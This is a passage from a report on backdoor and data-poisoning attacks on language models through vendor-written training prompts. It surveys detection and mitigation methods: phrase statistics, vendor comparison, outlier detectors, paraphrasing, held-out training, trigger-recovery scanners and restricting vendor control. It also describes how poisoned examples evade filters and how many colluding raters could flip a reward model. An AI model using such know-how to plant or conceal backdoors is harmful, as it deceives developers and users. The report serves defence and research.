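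Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, tested an attack on this kind of expansion. Their target was a safeguard classifier, which screens prompts for attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. In their setup, a developer collects new examples of such attempts, has a model write variations, and trains the classifier on them. The attacker could change only the collected examples, all of which were labeled "unsafe". Eighteen altered examples, with about three variations each, made up roughly 1% of the 6,000 training examples. That was enough to make the classifier block up to 100% of harmless prompts of a chosen kind or, in a separate attack, miss up to 96% of harmful prompts that contained a trigger. The altered examples contained hidden instructions to the model that wrote the variations, so the experiment does not show how well an ordinary-looking pattern would spread by itself.

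## Checking the prompts and dividing control over them

A client can search a vendor's prompts before training, test the model afterwards, or divide the work so that no vendor controls enough of it to plant a backdoor. The simplest search only requires running a counting program on the delivered file.

### Searching for phrases

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, treat a trigger as an extreme case of the accidental patterns that honest writers leave in their work. Their test takes in every prompt with its label. For each word or phrase it computes

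z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

where n is the number of prompts that contain the phrase, p̂ is the share of those prompts with a particular label, and p₀ is that label's share of the whole dataset. The score tells the client how far the phrase departs from the usual mix of labels, in units of the variation that chance would produce.

In the delivery of 10,000 reviews, half of them positive, the planted phrase appears twenty times, always in a positive review. With p̂ = 1, p₀ = 0.5 and n = 20, z is 4.47, which is unlikely to occur by chance even in a file with tens of thousands of phrases.

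The trouble is that honest words score higher. The counts below are invented, apart from those for the planted phrase:

| Word or phrase | Reviews containing it | Positive | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 400 | 380 | 18.0 |
| The planted phrase | 20 | 20 | 4.5 |
| One writer's favourite expression | 14 | 12 | 2.7 |
| "delivery" | 900 | 460 | 0.7 |

A person therefore has to go through the list and ask why each phrase would be a sign of praise. The reason is obvious for "excellent" but not for "to be honest". The list might contain several hundred phrases, but that is still much less to read than the 2,160 reviews needed for a good chance of noticing the phrase unaided.

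A planted phrase also becomes easier to detect as the attacker adds more examples containing it. If the phrase always has the same label in a balanced dataset, z equals √n, where n is the number of examples containing the phrase. Twenty correctly labelled reviews would probably be too few to plant a backdoor, and the 250 that might be enough would raise z to 15.8.

He and colleagues wanted a filter that works without a reader, so they discarded every example containing a word whose score was more than 18 standard deviations from the average score. They poisoned 20% of each of four datasets and falsified the labels. These are the ranges over the four datasets for the version that counts single words:

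| Trigger | Poisoned examples missed | Clean examples discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0% | 0–3.6% |
| An inserted sentence | 0% | 0.3–24.6% |
| A fixed grammatical pattern | 0.5–25.9% | 1.1–26.5% |

This cut-off would miss the twenty reviews. Chance alone spreads the scores by about one unit, so a score of 4.47 is far less than 18 standard deviations from the average. The filter works in the experiments because a trigger in 20% of a dataset appears thousands of times.

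It held up fairly well with less poison. When He and colleagues used the grammatical pattern in only 1% of the data, the filter missed 17.1% of the poisoned film reviews and discarded 18.7% of the clean ones. On a question-answering dataset it missed 0.4% and discarded 20.6%. (At 5% and 10% the paper prints exactly the same error rates for both datasets, so one pair is probably a copying mistake.)

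A filter that removes most of the poisoned examples may still fail to stop the attack. On news articles, a combined filter for words and grammar removed about 93% of the poisoned examples, yet the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. The remaining examples, between 1% and 2% of the data, were enough because their labels were wrong. Partial removal should help more against correct-label poisoning, which needs many more examples to work.

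Raghuram and colleagues tested a similar search on poisoned examples that had correct labels. They compared how often each word appeared in positive and negative film reviews and ranked the words by the logarithm of the ratio. When the trigger word "seriously" appeared in 5% of the positive reviews, it ranked first with a score of 2.71, and the next word scored 2.34.

That gap is too small to be conclusive, so they also inserted the highest-ranked words into negative reviews and checked whether the trained model's classification changed. Inserting "seriously" made it classify 91% of them as positive, and the other leading candidates had much less effect. This test is good at separating a trigger from an ordinary word of praise, because adding a word like "excellent" to a furious complaint shouldn't be enough to make the model classify it as positive.

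For longer triggers, the client would have to insert whole phrases, because one word of a three-word trigger usually isn't enough to set it off. If the client built the phrases from the 100 most suspicious words, it would have 970,200 ordered combinations of three to try. It can avoid most of that work by counting the phrases that occur in the file. Wrong labels and mixtures of synonyms also forced the researchers to lower the threshold and test more candidates.

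### Free-text answers

None of this works directly on a memo or a conversation, because nearly every answer is different. The client first has to reduce each answer to something countable, such as whether it refuses the request, names a certain company or recommends a lawyer. For preference pairs, the outcome could be whether the rater chose the longer answer.

Suppose a supplier's name appears in 2% of all answers, but in six of the twenty answers to prompts that contain a certain phrase. By chance, it would appear in 0.4 of those twenty answers on average, so z is 8.9. The formula overstates the significance when the expected count is this low, but the exact probability of six or more is still about two in a million.

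The weak point is that the client has to choose which outcomes to count. Names and refusals are easy to count, but the client probably won't think to count memos that leave out one particular risk. Each extra outcome also multiplies the number of tests, which produces more chance results that someone has to review.

### Comparing one vendor with others

A client with several vendors can compare how often a phrase appears in each vendor's prompts, which requires no labels or outcomes. If a phrase appears once per 10,000 prompts from the other vendors but 20 times per 10,000 from one vendor, it is worth investigating, whatever the answers contain. If every prompt were written independently, a difference that large would almost never occur by chance.

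Prompts aren't independent. One contractor may paste the same instruction into fifty tasks, or everyone at a vendor may imitate an example in its training manual. Wording also depends on the assignment, so a vendor hired to write about insurance will use phrases that rarely appear elsewhere. The fairest comparison is between vendors that received the same assignment.

Knowing who wrote the twenty prompts helps explain where the phrase came from. If one contractor wrote them all, the likely causes are a verbal habit or a dishonest individual. If fifteen contractors wrote them, the phrase probably originated in the vendor's instructions, which the client can ask to see.

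A client can use the same arithmetic to find missing topics. If it expects 2% of 10,000 prompts to cover children's medicine and gets 20 instead of 200, z is −12.9. Missing prompts are harder to detect on small topics. A client that expects five prompts on a subject will receive none about 0.7% of the time by chance, so a check of 1,000 such subjects would find about seven gaps even if no one had tampered with the prompts.

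Comparison fails against a trigger that is common everywhere, such as "please", because twenty extra uses would not stand out among thousands. The label test may still catch the trigger if the extra uses shift the mix of labels enough. Comparison also fails when one vendor supplies everything on a subject, which is when leaving topics out does the most damage.

A client could pay a second vendor to write a comparison sample on the same assignment, but if the sample is too small, innocent phrases can look peculiar to the first vendor. If a phrase is normal for the assignment and occurs twenty times in 10,000 prompts, a sample of 1,000 would miss it 14% of the time. A sample of 2,000 would miss it only 2% of the time.

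### Looking for unusual prompts

Instead of counting, many defences look for examples that seem out of place, by turning each prompt or answer into a list of numbers and searching for clusters or outliers. Khaddaj and colleagues' objection that poisoned examples need not be unusual applies to all of these defences, and recent measurements mostly support it.

In experiments by He and colleagues, a clustering method missed 2.6% of the poisoned question-answering examples when they made up 20% of the data. At 5% it missed all of them, and at 1% it missed 99.3%. A vendor's trigger is likely to appear at these lower rates.

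*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of three newer detectors on a collection of mathematics problems, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Each detector flagged the most unusual 2% of examples, based on the prompts, the answers or both. Most combinations of detector and text found no poisoned examples, while picking 2% at random would have found about two.

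*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used a small language model to score prompts for fluency, and the poisoned prompts scored better than the clean ones. The paper also tested a filter that removes examples whose answers the partly trained model predicts poorly. The model predicted the poisoned answers better than the clean ones, and on two of the three tasks, the filter ranked almost every clean example as more suspicious than every poisoned one.

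A filter that removed the most predictable answers instead would have separated them almost perfectly in that test. But a client doesn't know in advance whether to remove the most or the least predictable answers. Ordinary easy examples also have predictable answers, so this filter would probably discard a lot of useful data.

The best recent figures come from *TraceGuard* (2026), which caught an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples across 19 datasets and wrongly flagged 5.4% of clean ones. The datasets were multimodal, though, and the method may depend on relationships that text-only prompts don't have. Even if the rates carried over, a client with twenty poisoned reviews among 10,000 would get a list of about 560, nearly all of them clean. The client could feasibly read that many, but would waste good data by deleting them all.

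Published detection rates often come without false-alarm rates. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a study of the related problem of poisoned documents in search systems, surveyed 21 evaluations of defences and found that 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold in use. Thresholds can also be fragile. In the same study, padding the poisoned documents with meaningless text raised one detector's miss rate from zero to 98.6%, although the detector still ranked most poisoned documents above clean ones.

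Clustering is probably more useful for organising the reading. If a program groups similar prompts, twenty variations on an odd sentence appear together, and a reader doesn't have to remember a phrase from several hundred prompts earlier. Grouping would also make repeated subjects easier to notice. It wouldn't help much with prompts meant to provoke harmful answers because, as Rando and Tramèr point out, developers expect that data to contain harmful prompts.

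### Rewriting the prompts

A client that can't find the trigger might still remove it by having a language model reword every prompt, which would often break up a trigger that is a fixed phrase.

Correct-label poisoning should be especially vulnerable to this because it needs so much repetition. If 250 of 5,000 positive reviews contain the phrase and it survives in a fifth of them, 50 reviews still contain it, or 1% of the positive reviews. In Raghuram and colleagues' small model, correct-label attacks at that rate succeeded at most 10% of the time. Applying that result here is an extrapolation, and it assumes that the other 200 reviews contribute nothing to the attack.

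Rewording the vendor's prompts could leave part of the association between the trigger and the backdoor behavior intact. A model that rewords "give your honest opinion" could easily write "candid", and in one of Raghuram's models a trigger with "candid" in place of "honest" still worked on 96% of short film reviews and about 67% of restaurant and product reviews. The researchers changed the word only when testing the model, so they didn't measure the effect of training on prompts with a mixture of synonyms.

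Rewriting does not address topic triggers, one-sided questions or missing prompts. When Draganov and colleagues reworded the answers in the Phantom Transfer data, the planted preference fell by only about a third.

However, a careless paraphrase of a legal or medical prompt may change a word the expert chose precisely, so that the expert's answer is no longer correct. The client should also rewrite either all the prompts or none of them. If it rewrote only the prompts from one vendor, or only those with one label, the rewriting model's style would become a new pattern for the trained model to learn. Experiments on defences during training have confirmed that a rewriting model's style can be a trigger.

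### Training without one vendor

Another option is to train two models, one with a vendor's data and one without it, and compare them. Any behaviour that appears only in the first model probably depends on that vendor's data. *TARE* (2026) similarly uses a matching model that was never poisoned as a control when judging the downsides of backdoor defences.

The comparison alone doesn't reveal a hidden trigger, because both models behave normally until someone types it. But the trigger must appear in the vendor's prompts, which the client has. The client can insert each phrase that this vendor uses unusually often into the same set of neutral prompts and check where the two models' answers diverge. This narrows the search from every possible phrase to perhaps a few hundred.

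Some differences will not indicate a backdoor. A vendor hired to improve tax advice should change the model's answers about tax, and leaving out the vendor's data may make the model worse. A second training run with different random settings would show how much the answers vary by chance.

Leaving out one vendor's data at a time requires training an extra model for each vendor. If the client already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find its source, it can train fewer models by leaving out half of the remaining suspects' data in each round. With 16 vendors and one culprit, four rounds would be enough. This method fails if several vendors contributed to the backdoor, or if removing half of the data changes the behaviour for other reasons.

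A client may be unable to afford even four extra runs of a large model, and would probably use a smaller one instead. A clean result from the smaller model would be hard to interpret, because greater model size helped the attacker in some of the earlier experiments and hindered it in others.

### Recovering a trigger from the finished model

A buyer of a finished model, or a client that no longer has the training data, can examine only the model itself. Microsoft has developed a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signatures of a backdoored model and says that a practical scanner should assume nothing about the trigger or the planted behaviour. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a fixed planted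 output and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models trained to write insecure code.

With only 13 clean models, a test whose true false-alarm rate was 20% would still produce no alarms about one time in eighteen.

The scanner relies partly on the model having memorised some of its poisoned training data. It samples text from the model without a real prompt, which may make pieces of that data appear. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it.

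*TARE* found even less in a model that had learned 1,000 planted outputs, each a random string of eight tokens. The model produced them every time the trigger appeared, but none appeared in 300,000 samples without the trigger. Random strings may be unusually hard to produce by chance, and the search was for the planted outputs rather than the trigger. Still, the result shows that a model can learn a backdoor perfectly and reveal none of the planted outputs in this kind of test.

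The method may work especially poorly for vendor-written prompts. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict only the answers, so a trigger that appears only in prompts may leave less memorised text to sample than one in data where the developer trains on every token.

*ToxScreen* (2026) compares several ways to recover a trigger without the training data. Three methods that use the model's gradients to adjust a string step by step never found the trigger. Instead, they produced generic strings that got past the model's safety training whether or not it had a backdoor. Another method tested a list of candidate strings and measured how often each one set off the bad behaviour. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

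This helps a client that kept the prompts, because the prompts supply the list. The client still needs some idea of the bad behaviour to recognise a success.

A recovered string isn't necessarily the one somebody planted. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers in backdoored models. Whether the recovered string is the original makes little difference when a client is deciding whether to release a model, but it matters a great deal when the client is about to accuse a vendor.

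An attacker who edits a model's weights directly can, in principle, hide a backdoor using the same mathematics that protects digital signatures. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through training data have no such protection against someone who can inspect the weights, which would help the client. However, the attacks it adapts all use falsified labels, and searching for a backdoor may still be slow without a cryptographic barrier.

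### Searching for a poisoned task

When a backdoor's trigger is a kind of task, an auditor has no trigger phrase to recover. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) audited models that had learned to insert an attacker's chosen content whenever they performed one task, such as writing a short verse. Their auditor has the model from before and after fine-tuning, but none of the training data.

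The audit starts with prompts from 141 tasks. For each task, it compares the old and new models' next-token probabilities. It picks the three tasks where these differ most, samples answers to them from both models, and searches for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the new model's answers and in none of the old model's.

The audit identified the right task in 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Only 53 of the attacks had succeeded, meaning they placed the content in 60% of answers, and the audit identified the right task in 45 of those. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

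Both steps were necessary. When the researchers gave the audit the right task but dropped the comparison with the old model, it detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also flagged 96 of 430 clean checks. When they skipped the first step and searched all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Honest training also introduces repeated phrases. The full audit's one false alarm came from "make sure", which a clean model had picked up while learning to summarise dialogues.

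The audit is weaker in conditions closer to a vendor's. With 40 or 100 kinds of task in the clean training data instead of 20, legitimate changes pushed the poisoned task off the shortlist, and the audit identified at most two of 12 models. Lengthening the shortlist to ten tasks let the audit identify eight. When the poisoned task wasn't among the candidates, the audit passed 100 of the 108 models as clean.

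The method also searches for repeated wording, so it would presumably miss a model that criticised one company in different words each time. It missed attacks that inserted "Birds" into verses because the old model wrote about birds too. A client could replace the old model in the comparison with one trained the same way but without the vendor's data. Both models would then have learned the honest tasks from other vendors, so they should have fewer innocent differences.

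### Defences during training

Some defences try to remove a backdoor without finding it. The simplest is to continue training on clean data. Raghuram and colleagues got mixed results when they did this with 20,000 restaurant reviews. With 100,000, the attack's success rate fell to 53% on the film reviews it had targeted and below 10% on three other collections.

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the defender plants four backdoors of its own in 4% of the training data, each linking a meaningless trigger to a string of random words. This is meant to make the model treat the attacker's trigger and the defender's triggers alike. In a second round of training, the defender uses 128 clean examples to teach the model to answer normally when the defender's triggers appear, which should also weaken the attacker's trigger.

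They tested this on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, four kinds of trigger and two planted behaviours, either insulting the user or refusing to help. These are the lowest and highest attack success rates over the sixteen combinations:

| Defence | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 96% |
| More training on 128 clean examples | 1% | 95% |
| Removing odd words from users' prompts | 29% | 94% |
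| Mixing in parameters from a clean model | 0% | 83% |
| Planting and removing the defender's triggers | 0% | 4% |

One of the four triggers was the style of prompts reworded by GPT-4o rather than a fixed phrase, and the defence worked against it too. In the smaller model, the attacker's and defender's triggers changed the internal state in partly the same directions, which supports the explanation.

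The defence reduces quality. A version of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on clean data followed 90% of test instructions correctly, compared with 77% to 89% for the defended versions. Some of that loss comes from the attack, because the poisoned models had also become worse.

A more serious concern is that the results depend heavily on the number of planted triggers. In a smaller model, four triggers held the insulting behaviour to at most 0.5%. With six, the attack succeeded between 39% and 97% of the time. With only one, an attack that used a grammatical pattern succeeded 99% of the time. A client that doesn't know the attacker's trigger cannot measure whether it has picked the right number.

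All of these attacks poisoned 20% of the data and paired the trigger with plainly bad answers. The defense may not carry over to correct-label poisoning, where the trigger appears with a normal answer and the model is less likely to group the trigger with the defender's nonsense.

### Dividing control

Besides trying to detect or undo what a vendor has done, a client can restrict what each vendor decides. Raghuram and colleagues list the possibilities for an ordinary classification task. If the client writes the instruction and workers supply the texts and labels, workers can still tamper with the texts but not the instruction. If workers supply only the labels, they are limited to wrong-label poisoning.

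The most complete protection is for the client to write the prompts itself or take them from its users, because no vendor then controls which phrases and topics appear. Neither source is entirely safe, since employees can be dishonest and users are outsiders. However, clients buy prompts because they can't produce them. A software company has few people who could write a hard question about kidney disease, and users rarely ask for things the model can't yet do.

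For preference data, Rando and Tramèr suggest in a footnote that one person could write the prompt and another rank the answers. They didn't test this, and they note that Bai and colleagues hadn't tried it because having one person do both gave good results.

A little arithmetic shows what the separation would achieve. Suppose a share s of the people who rank the attacker's prompts are working with the attacker and always choose the harmful answer, while honest raters choose it by mistake with probability e. The reward model learns roughly how often people preferred the harmful answer, and it reverses its ranking only if that exceeds one half:

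s + (1 − s) · e > 1/2

If honest raters are wrong 10% of the time, the attacker needs to control 44% of the raters. If they are wrong 37% of the time, which is about the rate at which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its crowdworkers, 21% is enough. Assigning raters at random within one vendor therefore protects well against a few dishonest contractors but not against the vendor's management, so a different company would have to do the ranking.

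Honest ranking can't stop a vendor from planting a pattern in which every preference is correct, such as a phrase that appears only in requests for long explanations. The client still has to examine the prompts to find such patterns.

The developer can also use different prompts for the reward model and for reinforcement learning, which removes the reuse that Rando and Tramèr call a crucial assumption of their attack. A topic trigger such as a politician's name would still appear in the reinforcement learning prompts, because ordinary users write it anyway. This separation is impossible in direct preference optimisation, and it doesn't help when the vendor sells the reinforcement learning tasks.

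### Records and official guidance

Most of these measures depend on knowing who wrote each prompt or demonstration. A useful record would list the vendor, an identifier for the writer, the assignment, the instructions in force at the time, and any language model used in drafting. With those details, a client can compare vendors fairly, trace a suspicious phrase to one contractor, and remove a single source's work without discarding the rest.

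In May 2025, security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published advice on securing AI data. They recommend tracking where data came from and using cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to detect whether anyone has altered it. NIST, the US standards institute, includes clean-label poisoning in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

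Signatures would help in a case like the Mercor breach if an intruder changed a dataset after the vendor had signed it. They don't protect against whoever wrote the prompts, because a file containing a trigger can have a valid signature.

A client that needs outside experts can still keep some control at modest cost. It can set the list of topics and the number of prompts for each, then check the counts on delivery. It can also hire a second vendor to write a fifth of the prompts on the most important subjects, and have the ranking done by people who wrote none of the prompts. The second vendor's prompts are also training data, so the money spent on them isn't wasted. This is hardest to arrange in narrow specialities, where only one company may have the right experts and nobody else may be qualified to check its work.
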